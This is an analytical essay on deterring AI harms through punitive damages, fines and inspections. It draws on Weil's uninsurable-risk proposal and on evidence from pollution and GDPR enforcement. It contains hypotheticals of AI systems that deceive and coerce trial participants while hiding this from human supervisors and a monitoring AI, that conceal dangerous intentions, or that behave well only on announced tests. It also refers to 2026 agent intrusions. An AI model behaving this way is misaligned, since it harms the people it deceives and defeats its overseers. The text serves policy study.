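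A multiplier could be defended as a deterrent rather than a punishment. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, argues that courts and scholars have been so preoccupied with proportionality that they have neglected deterrence, particularly the goal of making defendants bear the cost of widespread harms. Lawyers can also avoid part of the problem by bringing the other victims into the case through a class action, but only if they know those victims exist.

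### The bedbug case

One federal appeals court has taken into account the chance that a wrongdoer will escape liability. Its case involved a brother and sister bitten by bedbugs at a Motel 6 in Chicago in November 2000. The motel had known about the insects since 1998, when it refused its exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500. Managers told desk clerks to call the bedbugs "ticks". The motel had marked the pair's room as unfit to rent until treated, but rented it anyway on a night when guests filled 190 of its 191 rooms.

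In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.*, the jury awarded each plaintiff $5,000 in compensatory damages and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37.2 to 1. The motel's owner argued that the Constitution capped punitive damages at four times the compensatory award, or $20,000 each. Posner (2003) upheld the full amount. He reasoned that a wrongdoer who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much when caught, and that the motel may have delayed lawsuits by passing off its bedbugs as ticks.

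Posner's other reasons are relevant to small AI harms. If punitive damages stopped at $20,000 each, the case would have been worth only $50,000, and the plaintiffs might have struggled to find a lawyer. Posner also thought the owner's stubborn defense was meant to build a reputation that would discourage other guests from suing.

The decision endorses the principle of the damage multiplier without calculating one. Each plaintiff received $191,000 in total, or 38.2 times the loss, which the 1/p rule would justify if p were about 2.6%. Posner made no such estimate. He called the jury's number arbitrary and suspected that the jurors had chosen $1,000 for each of the 191 rooms. That method would be harder to defend after the Williams decision, because the guests in the other rooms were not part of the case. Posner also wrote that the reasons for punitive damages are weaker in cases about billion-dollar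 oil spills and other huge economic losses. His reasoning therefore applies much better to a chatbot that upsets many people slightly than to an agent that destroys a company's data.

In the motel case, a district manager refused the motel manager's request to close the building for spraying. Under Illinois law, the district manager's knowledge counted as the company's because he was a management-level employee. At OpenAI in 2026, the staff who knew about the agents' message board were not the leaders who handled the July outage. A plaintiff who had to prove recklessness would need to find someone who understood the danger and was senior enough for that knowledge to count as the company's.

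### Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophes that did not happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages to address a different gap in deterrence. Some AI disasters would cost more than the developer or any insurer could pay, and the worst might leave no working courts. Weil calls this danger *uninsurable risk*. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. A developer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for this risk earlier, in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

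Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part, and it hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk was

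0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Shared among the 100 participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Under Weil's rule, the developer pays $2 billion for harm that never happened. The 1/p rule makes up for past harms that went unpunished, such as injuries to participants in earlier trials who never learned of the deception. If every injured participant sued and won, p would be one and the 1/p rule would add nothing to the $10 million, while Weil's rule would still add $2 billion. The developer of a coding assistant that left many unnoticed flaws but could never cause a catastrophe would owe multiplied damages under the 1/p rule and no extra damages under Weil's.

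The $2 billion award in Weil's proposal sets the right incentive only if a developer that runs such a risk is certain to pay it in a smaller case. If the chance of paying is 5%, the developer expects to pay only $100 million for a $2 billion risk. Correcting for this would require a $40 billion award, which many developers could not pay.

Several groups of victims may sue over the same system, so Weil also needs a way to share out the charge. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

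S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the uninsurable risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm.

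In the clinical trial, CP/CT is 1/100 and EP equals EA, so S is $20 million. Suppose the system also causes $10 million in billing errors that have no connection with its deceptive behaviour. Total compensable harm rises to $20 million and EA falls to 0.5. Each participant still receives

$2 billion × (0.1/20) × (1/0.5) = $20 million,

while the victims of the billing errors receive no punitive damages. The developer can't lower its punitive bill by fixing the billing errors. It has to make the system less deceptive.

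### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Weil suggests that specialists estimate N by testing the model. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate the probability that the model could follow it and the probability that it would if it could. The jury would then judge, without hindsight, what a reasonable developer should have believed when it trained or released the model.

Small disagreements about remote risks would greatly change the award. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing human extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the first risk adds $1 billion to N. The extinction risk adds $80 billion, even if the jury counts only the eight billion people now alive. An expert who thought extinction ten times less likely would reduce N from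 $81 billion to $9 billion, and there is no record of past extinctions with which to check either estimate.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury will know more than a regulator did because it will have seen how the system failed. This is only partly convincing, since a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate. A $2 million test that would halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth requiring if the risk is above 0.0004%. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%, but a jury does, because its award would be $200 million at 0.02% and $20 billion at 2%.

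Weil also argues that juries don't need to be accurate, as long as their errors balance out and developers expect to pay about the right amount. But the errors don't balance out if large awards would bankrupt the developer, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose half of all juries would award $200 million and the other half $3.8 billion, for an average of $2 billion. A developer with $1 billion in assets would pay either $200 million or $1 billion, for an average of only $600 million. A legislature could reduce the variation in awards by writing a simpler formula into law. Weil would welcome a good formula but thinks the technical knowledge to write one doesn't exist yet.

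### Warning incidents that never come

Punitive damages can reduce an uninsurable risk of catastrophe only if a dangerous system is likely to cause a smaller harm first, as Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability*. A system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be able to conceal its intentions until then.

Weil thinks there need not be many warning cases, or even any, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably produce one. He also thinks some systems will show that they are dangerous because they have narrow or short-term goals, or because they attempt something ambitious and fail. The intrusions of 2026, which did limited damage, give this some support because they show that current models produce warnings. More capable models may not produce them.

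Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. The developer of the clinical-trial system could train it never to deceive patients but leave its general tendency to deceive unchanged. Weil's formula offers some protection, because preventing most of the related small harms doesn't reduce the total punitive charge. But if the developer prevents all of them, there is no lawsuit and no charge. Weil acknowledges this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it.

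A developer could achieve the same result by hiding the incidents. If a court could have treated the intrusions that Anthropic found in its logs in July 2026 as evidence of a $2 billion risk, the company would have had a strong reason not to look for them. Weil's proposal therefore needs a separate duty to keep records and report incidents, with penalties large enough to outweigh the benefit of staying silent.

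### The legal obstacles and recent bills

The award in Weil's clinical-trial example has a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 200 to 1, higher than the 145 to 1 that the Supreme Court rejected in State Farm. The Court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that could have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But the Williams decision limits this comparison to potential harm to the plaintiff, and most of the potential victims in Weil's example are not parties to the case.

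Courts would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil told the AXRP podcast that he would not count on this, since courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell's earlier argument for linking punitive damages to the chance that an injurer escapes liability. A state legislature could remove the requirement by statute. The statute would also give developers clear notice, which might answer some of the constitutional objections.

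The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 or more deaths, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill has no clause on punitive damages and leaves existing claims in place, so a plaintiff seeking punitive damages would still face the ordinary rules. It also creates no liability for a near miss, the kind of case on which Weil's proposal depends.

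An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To recover even compensatory damages for those catastrophes, a victim would have to prove recklessness or a failure to publish.

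### The case for relying on regulation

Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing advanced AI. He was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which would give that role to regulation and use lawsuits to fill the gaps. The paper points out that a company can't pay for harm beyond its resources, and that judges sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they consider full liability unfair. Case law also develops slowly, because a lawsuit can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first and create no precedent.

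They also doubt that liability restrains the most dangerous companies. The developers most eager to release powerful models may be those that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of damages does little to deter a company that is sure nothing will go wrong. A regulator can require the same precautions of every company, whatever it believes about the risk. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, has to judge the risk before release. He would also have legislatures set the liability rules in advance, to avoid waiting for courts to develop them case by case.

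Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage innovation in products whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer. Weil thinks subsidies are a better way to reward such benefits. He adds that regulators understand the technology less well than developers do, and may require useless precautions while missing valuable ones. Liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

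Weil's case is weakest on attribution. He expects AI harms to be fairly concentrated and traceable, unlike the effects of carbon emissions. But Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Neither larger punitive awards nor strict liability would help that victim, who has nobody to sue. Weil's reply is more persuasive for obvious failures such as the clinical trial, where the victims know which system injured them.

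### Do punitive damages deter in practice?

In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations in Environmental and Safety Torts* (1998), the economist W. Kip Viscusi compared the safety records of the handful of American states that generally don't allow punitive damages with those of the other states. If punitive damages make companies more careful, states without them should have more toxic releases and more accidents, after adjusting for other differences between the states. Viscusi found no significant difference of this kind and concluded that punitive damages impose costs on companies without making people safer.

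The legal scholars Theodore Eisenberg and David Luban published critical replies in the same volume of the journal. Eisenberg questioned whether Viscusi's data could show a deterrent effect. Juries award punitive damages in only a small share of cases, so abolishing them may change a company's expected penalty too little for a comparison of states to detect. Few states lack punitive damages, and some of those allow double or triple damages under consumer protection laws. A company with plants across the country may also follow one safety policy everywhere, so comparing states would miss any effect the threat of punitive damages had on that policy.

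Viscusi's result is still a reason for caution about current punitive damages, particularly because toxic releases, like many AI harms, can be hard to notice and connect with an injury. It is weaker evidence against a damage multiplier, since no state sets punitive damages at the level the 1/p rule requires. Comparing states in the same way would reveal little about AI developers, because they usually release the same model in every state.

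## What pollution enforcement shows about inspections and fines

Pollution fines are easier to study than punitive damages. American regulators have imposed them for decades, and large factories with a water-pollution permit must measure their discharges and report them every month. Economists can therefore compare discharges before and after a fine, both at the fined factory and at neighbouring factories.

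Pollution also resembles many AI harms. A mill's wastewater may do a little damage to thousands of people downstream, and an illness may appear years later, when no one can tell which mill was responsible. The mill's managers know much more than the regulator about what it releases and what releasing less would cost. An AI developer has a similar advantage, because it holds the logs and knows how it trained the model.

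The main difference from AI is that pollution law covers a list of known substances. A permit sets a numerical limit for each one, and a plant that exceeds the limit has broken the law even if nobody can show that it hurt anyone. The regulator does not have to do the difficult work of noticing a harm, recognising its cause and tracing it to a company. No comparable measure exists for deceptive chatbots or for security flaws in AI-written code. Studies of water pollution therefore mainly show what happens at the last of the four steps, when the authorities know about a violation and have to decide whether to punish it.

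### One more fine at American paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, collected records on 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. They looked at discharges of suspended solids and of organic matter that uses up oxygen in the water. The mills committed 423 violations and received 24 fines, averaging $48,000 each. That is about one fine for every 18 violations, close to the 5% chance of paying in the running example, although one fine can cover several violations.

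To estimate the effect of a fine, the researchers built a statistical model that predicts whether a mill will exceed its pollution limit in a given month. The model accounts for inspections, warnings, the season, the mill's size, the local economy and lasting differences between mills. For each fine, they compared the state's predicted violation rate with the rate the model would have predicted without that fine. On average, one more fine lowered the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year.

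In an average month, about 2% of mills were in violation, so a state with ten mills would expect 2.4 violations a year. A single fine would prevent about 1.6 of them, mostly at the nine mills that were not fined.

Economists call the effect of a sanction on the company that receives it *specific deterrence*, and the effect on other companies that learn of it *general deterrence*. At the paper mills, general deterrence alone lowered the violation rate by 64%, and adding the fined mill's extra response brought the reduction to 67%. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to managers not knowing how strict their regulator is and learning from what happens to neighbouring mills. Managers also seem to give most weight to recent events. In the second year the reduction was only about 27%, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

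The two-thirds figure is uncertain, partly because it is based on only 24 fines, imposed by just eight of the 23 authorities. Regulators don't choose whom to fine at random, and a state that starts fining mills may be getting stricter in ways the data don't capture. Fines also tend to follow bad spells, after which violations might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward partly address this last concern by noting that bad spells lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

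A mill could also have responded to a fine by falsifying its reports. Employees who do this risk prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. But inspectors had to discuss each visit with the managers beforehand, so a mill could have quickly cut its pollution for the visit and lied the rest of the time without its reports showing a difference.

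### Does a fine change the company that pays it?

The evidence on specific deterrence is less consistent. Gray and Shimshack's 2011 research review, *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, concluded that inspections and sanctions substantially reduce later violations both at the targeted company and elsewhere. A 2025 study by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson casts some doubt on the effect at the targeted company. According to the University of Kansas' summary, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, they examined monthly records from 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six American states between 1997 and 2016. Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action against them, but private facilities showed no significant response.

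Private companies may still respond to fines. Earnhart and Jacobson's category of enforcement actions is broad, and the penalties may have been too small to matter to a private owner. Companies may also respond before they are sanctioned. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Shimshack (2007) describes a study of 249 power plants during a government campaign of lawsuits in the late 1990s. Plants that faced a high risk of a lawsuit cut their sulphur dioxide emissions, but actually being sued led to little further improvement. A study that measured only what plants did after they were sued would miss most of that effect.

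General deterrence could be strong among AI developers, because there are few large ones and they watch each other closely. Anthropic searched its own test records in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, although no regulator had fined either company. If one developer received a large fine, the others would hear about it within a day, but they would learn only about the kind of violation that regulators had found.

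### Penalties ten to twenty times higher

Sarah Stafford (2002) compared violations at 8,411 facilities before and after the EPA made the financial penalties for breaking hazardous-waste rules ten to twenty times as large. Shimshack reports that the probability of a violation fell by about 15%.

This 15% and the two-thirds at the paper mills don't show that certainty is four times as effective as severity, because the two studies measured different things. Stafford studied an increase in the penalties a facility could face but had no data on the fines regulators actually imposed, which may have risen much less. The paper-mill figure covers the year after an actual fine, when managers had fresh evidence that the regulator was serious. Mills also report every month, even without an inspection, while regulators learn of most hazardous-waste violations only by inspecting. Hazardous-waste rules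 are complicated, so some facilities may break them without realising it, which penalties can't easily prevent.

In a rougher comparison within one industry, the paper-mill data show that 1% larger fines were associated with a 0.11% lower violation rate. If the same relation held for much bigger changes, a tenfold increase in fines would cut violations by about 22%, which is not far from Stafford's result. Even this probably overstates the effect of a fine's size, because the estimate also reflects the difference between a fine and no fine.

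If companies cut violations by only 15% or 22% when penalties are ten or more times higher, a court that multiplied damages by ten or twenty might get much less extra care than the 1/p rule predicts. However, a multiplied award that a company has had to pay is a more convincing threat than a higher maximum in a penalty schedule.

The form of liability may also matter. Stafford (2003), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of State Regulation and Enforcement of Hazardous Waste*, used data on about 8,000 facilities and found that states with strict liability had fewer of the most serious violations, but not fewer violations overall. States that spent more on their waste programmes also had fewer serious violations but more record-keeping violations, and Shimshack points out that some companies may have stopped reporting their own offences. An AI developer that decides what to log could likewise respond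 to stricter enforcement by logging less.

### Warnings, inspections and an experiment in Gujarat

Regulators often issue a formal notice or order instead of a fine. The paper mills received 44 of these, and Shimshack and Ward detected no effect on violations at the mills that received them or at neighbouring mills. They conclude that even modest sanctions work as long as they cost the violator money.

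However, an earlier study of 41 American steelmakers, which Shimshack also describes, found that inspections and enforcement actions without fines improved compliance with air-pollution rules. A notice may worry managers if they expect a fine to follow, but it may have little effect on those who have seen many notices and no fines. If a state enforced California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act only by sending letters, developers would soon stop expecting fines.

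Inspections have a better record than notices, though their effects vary. Inspections of 77 American paper mills in the early 1980s reduced discharges of oxygen-depleting waste by up to 20% in the following quarter. In Shimshack and Ward's study of 217 mills, an additional inspection reduced violations by much less than an additional fine did, and the inspection's effect was mostly gone after a year. Research on workplace safety suggests that how well inspections work depends on the penalties behind them. American safety inspections reduced injuries by about 19% in the early 1980s and by only 1% in the mid-1990s, and inspections that led to penalties worked significantly better than those that didn't.

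The clearest test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with the state's environmental regulator on 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspection for half of the plants, which were selected at random rather than by the regulator. Because of this random selection, the result avoids the doubts about the paper-mill study.

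The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more. The researchers trace this weak result to poor targeting. Left to itself, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it suspected most as often as ten times. It also saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violators, and the random visits found few of them. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose itself produced three times as much reduction in pollution as a random one. (The same team got better results in Gujarat by changing how plants' auditors were chosen and paid.)

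More inspections of AI developers could fail in the same way. Visiting every developer twice as often would do little to raise the chance of a penalty if inspectors can't tell which model is dangerous or never penalise what they find. They would also have less to guide them than Gujarat's inspectors, who could take samples from chimneys.

### What happens when nobody is measuring

A regulator that measures only some of the time gives companies a reason to behave well at those times. American air-quality monitoring is an unusually good test of this, because many stations measure fine particles only once every six days and the EPA publishes the dates for the whole year in advance.

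In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite images to compare monitored and unmonitored days around stations that measured the air only one day in six. The air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. Nothing in nature follows a six-day cycle, and there was no such gap around stations that measured every day. The gap also disappeared after a station closed.

The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. Local governments may have contributed to the gap, since the county faces the consequences if it fails the standard. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that public air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, were 10% more likely on monitored days.

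Patchy monitoring saved the EPA and the states only about $12 million a year across some 600 stations. Measuring every six days cost about $21,000 a year per station, compared with about $41,000 for measuring daily.

Illegal oil discharges in the North Sea rose when they were harder to prove, even though they could still be detected. The Dutch coast guard's aircraft can find an oil slick by radar at any hour, but in the dark nobody on board can confirm by eye that it is oil, so a ship's owner can contest the evidence in court. Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, analysed surveillance flights from 1992 to 2011 and found a sudden rise in illegal discharges after sunset. The time of sunset in the Netherlands shifts by more than five hours between winter and summer, and the rise shifted with it, so the ships' daily routines can't explain it.

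The shift to dumping oil at night is good evidence that crews paid attention to the chance of conviction even when the punishment was mild. McDaid's *Half a million liters of oil dumped annually in North Sea* reports that Dutch fines for dumping oil were "exceptionally low". Total discharges still fell by more than three-quarters from 1992. Vollaard's *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2015), a working-paper version, found the shift to night only after 1999, when the rules became tighter. By then there was so much less dumping that the shift was small in absolute terms, so enforcement can prevent a great deal of harm even when offenders can evade some of it.

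From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn while the wheels were spinning. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed regulators' tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and in September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of evading the test. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

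Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests has cost it more than €30 billion. A penalty of that size should have deterred almost any company that thought it likely, so the people responsible presumably thought they wouldn't be caught. An AI developer could similarly train a model to behave well on the safety tests a regulator has announced, with little effect on how it behaves with customers. This might even happen by accident, if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes. A regulator would need unannounced tests, or records from ordinary use, to notice the difference.

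### Heavier penalties for repeat offenders

The EPA punishes repeated violations of air-pollution law more severely than isolated ones. A plant with a bad enough record becomes a "high priority violator" and faces closer scrutiny and larger fines until it fixes the problem. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer used data on plants' violations, fines and investments in pollution control to model how a plant decides when to invest. When they simulated a regime that collected the same fines but ignored a plant's history, damage from pollution rose by 164%.

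Escalation works in the model because a violation brings a fine and also moves the plant closer to the expensive status, so plants invest to stay out of it. The regulator can therefore deter violations with penalties it seldom has to impose. The 164% figure comes from a simulation and depends on the model being roughly right about how managers plan ahead.

Shimshack and Ward (2019) find less support for concentrating sanctions on the worst offenders. Using water-pollution data, they estimate that one more sanction prevents about ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at plants that rarely violate than when they aim it at frequent violators. Some plants may violate often because compliance is extremely expensive for them, for instance if their equipment is old, and another fine won't make it less expensive. The two results are compatible, because the prospect of escalation can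 keep most plants from becoming frequent violators even if the sanctions themselves do little to deter the few that already are.

New York's RAISE Act also uses escalation, since its maximum fine triples after the first violation. But a company's official history contains only the violations that someone detected. If a developer commits 20 violations and the state has an independent 5% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches at least two is only about 26%, so the developer would usually avoid the higher fine.

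### How much more certainty matters than size

Becker's case for rare, very large fines assumes that offenders care only about the expected penalty. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2014) tested this assumption using data on 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001. They measured certainty by how often federal authorities imposed sanctions and severity by how large the sanctions were, and compared both with the solids each plant discharged as a share of the amount its permit allowed.

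Increasing either the chance or the size of punishment reduced pollution where enforcement was already strong, and the chance of punishment had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either one was followed by more pollution. Earnhart and Friesen (2023), the published version, reached the same conclusions. The two also strengthened each other, so a higher chance of punishment had more effect when the punishment was large.

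Their explanation for the perverse result is that some managers obey the law because they think it right, and that a threat can weaken this motive. Suppose compliance costs $50,000 a year and a manager would give up $51,000 in profit to run a law-abiding plant. The manager complies without any threat. Now the regulator introduces a 5% chance of a $48,000 fine, which adds an expected penalty of $2,400. If the manager starts to see compliance as a business decision, and would now give up only $45,000 for its own sake, the two motives together are worth $47,400 and the plant violates. A fine of $480,000 would add $24,000 and restore compliance even if the manager's own motive fell to $40,000. (The figures are invented.)

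Another possible explanation is that regulators direct their few sanctions at plants where pollution is already rising, which would make weak enforcement look harmful when it is only ineffective. Either way, the finding suggests that small fines are a poor deterrent when a state rarely imposes them. A developer might come to treat an occasional fine under SB 53 as a fee for ignoring its safety plan.

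Studies using other methods have found different results. In the laboratory experiments in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2009), raising the penalty deterred more than an equivalent increase in the probability of punishment. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart 2012) presented regulated facilities with hypothetical choices and found them equally sensitive to the size and the probability of a penalty. Actual punishments seem to matter so much in the field perhaps because a mill manager has to guess the odds from what the regulator does, whereas laboratory subjects can be told them exactly.

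A survey of 233 American companies, which Shimshack also reviews, supports the same conclusion. 89% of respondents could recall enforcement actions against other companies, and 63% had taken some environmental measure after learning of one. But they often remembered what the other company had done wrong and not how much it paid. For many of them, the news was a reminder to check their own plant. If companies barely notice the size of other companies' fines, larger fines will add little general deterrence.

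On balance, the field evidence favours making punishment more certain, provided that the sanction costs the company something. It does not show that small fines would be enough to deter AI developers. Paper mills could often avoid a violation through better maintenance or closer attention, while an AI developer may have to delay a model worth far more than any fine a mill has faced. It is also harder to make punishment certain for AI developers. The mills reported their own violations, so a regulator could make punishment much more certain by fining more of them. Punishing every AI harm traced to a developer would achieve much less, because 90% of harms in the earlier example go undiscovered or untraced.

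In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Sally Simpson and colleagues systematically reviewed studies of pollution, workplace safety, fraud and other corporate offences. They found little consistent evidence that tougher laws or punishments alone deter companies. In a 2016 article that pooled 58 studies, several of the same researchers reported better results for regular inspections combined with advice and education, and the most consistent results for combinations of several measures. The underlying studies vary widely in quality and in their definitions of an offence.

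The review's weak result for punishment is hard to reconcile with a two-thirds fall in violations after a single fine. This may be partly because most early research measured only how the punished company behaved, not how neighbouring companies responded. But some compliance has little to do with punishment. Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, surveyed research on pollution, safety and tax, and concluded that inspections and sanctions have important effects but can't fully explain how companies behave. The average chemical plant in Earnhart and Friesen's sample released only 32% of the solids its permit allowed, so regulators could not have fined it for releasing twice as much.

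## What privacy enforcement shows about fines, lawsuits and disclosure

Pollution regulators could rely on the paper mills' own monthly reports, but privacy regulators seldom have anything similar. When a company collects personal data without permission or stores it carelessly, it does so inside its own systems, where customers and authorities can't see it. In this respect, privacy violations resemble AI harms more than water pollution does.

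Suppose an online shop leaves its customer database unprotected and thieves copy it. The customers notice nothing. Two years later, somebody uses one customer's details to take out a loan in her name. She notices the debt but can't tell which company lost her details, because dozens have held them. The other customers, whose details nobody has used yet, would struggle to show a court that they have lost anything.

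*Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) attributes much of the weak compliance with privacy laws to a lack of information about companies' practices. Customers can't leave a company over practices they don't know about, and lawyers can't sue over a problem they haven't identified or can't link to a recognised legal harm. Regulators can investigate, but finding violations in complicated systems takes more money than they usually have.

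A privacy regulator, though, can often punish a prohibited act, such as collecting data without consent, without identifying anyone the act harmed. Environmental regulators can do the same when a company violates a pollution permit.

### €7.1 billion in European fines

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a lawful basis, such as consent, for using personal data, to tell people what they do with the data, and to keep it secure. National regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

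Data protection authorities in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the United Kingdom had announced about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed €4.04 billion of this, or 57%. Nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies. The three largest went to Meta (€1.2 billion), Amazon (€746 million) and TikTok (€530 million), and together they make up more than a third of the total.

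The €7.1 billion is the total that regulators have imposed in fines, not the amount they have collected. Companies in most of these countries have successfully appealed some fines. In Ireland, a fine becomes payable only after a court has confirmed it, so a company can keep the money while it contests the fine.

Even a complete record of payments would not measure deterrence. Total fines equal the number of violations times the chance of punishing each one times the average fine. Suppose companies commit 1,000 violations a year and regulators fine 5% of them €10 million each, for a total of €500 million. If regulators then fine 10% and companies respond by halving their violations, the total is still €500 million. If fines deterred everyone, the total would be zero. Regulators imposed about €1.2 billion in fines in each of the last two years, but companies' behaviour could have improved or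 worsened over that time.

Official reviews have relied on such figures anyway. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that the European Commission declared the law an overall success after two years, based on a survey of public awareness and a count of regulators' actions.

### What companies changed after the GDPR

Researchers who looked at companies' behaviour were less impressed. Lancieri reviewed 26 studies of the GDPR and a similar Californian law, and none found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Lancieri cites one study of 2,000 popular websites, which found that 92% tracked visitors before giving them any notice. The Irish regulator examined 38 large companies and other organisations more than 18 months after the GDPR took effect and found that 92% were still not complying.

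Breaking the rules on consent can be profitable. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites in September 2019. Only 11.8% met minimum legal requirements, which include making tracking as easy to refuse as to accept. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A website that sells targeted advertising earns money from those extra consents, and because so many other sites were also breaking the rules, it had little reason to expect a fine.

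Five suppliers provided all 680 pop-ups, so Nouwens and colleagues suggest that regulators concentrate on the suppliers. An AI regulator could likewise concentrate on developers, since many other businesses build their products on a few developers' models.

Lancieri's conclusion depends partly on how much improvement counts as meaningful. Nouwens and colleagues cite the same study of 2,000 websites as evidence that consent tools reduced tracking, although 90% of the sites still used cookies that could identify individual visitors. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) summarises other research which found that websites shared data with fewer outside companies after the GDPR. Lancieri's review also came too early to show the effect of most of the largest fines.

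The GDPR gives individuals the right to see their data and have it deleted, which could reveal violations, but few people use these rights. *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) describes surveys in which about 40% of people said before the law took effect that they would definitely use the right to deletion. One to two years after it took effect, only about 15% had done so. A right to demand an AI developer's logs would probably uncover few harms because few people would use it.

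A much larger study, *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), shows which kinds of rule companies obeyed. It covers more than 585,000 privacy policies that over 75,000 German firms posted between 2014 and 2021. The GDPR requires a policy to include certain facts, such as the legal basis for using the data, and to be written in clear language. A regulator can use a list to check whether the required facts are there, but clarity is a matter of opinion.

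After the GDPR took effect, privacy policies covered about 50% more topics, and the amount of relevant information in them rose by almost 80%. Readability hardly changed, with one standard score getting 4% worse and another 0.4% better. This fits the researchers' model, which assumes that an inspector is more likely to detect missing information than unclear writing, and predicts that firms will focus on avoiding the violations that are more likely to be detected.

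Regulators' funding made little difference to firms' disclosures. Each of the 16 German states has its own data protection authority, and in 2018 the authorities' budgets ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm. Firms in states with better-funded authorities disclosed no more than others. The readability of their disclosures fell slightly less on one of the two scores, but moving from the lowest budget to the highest would offset less than one percentage point of the 4% decline.

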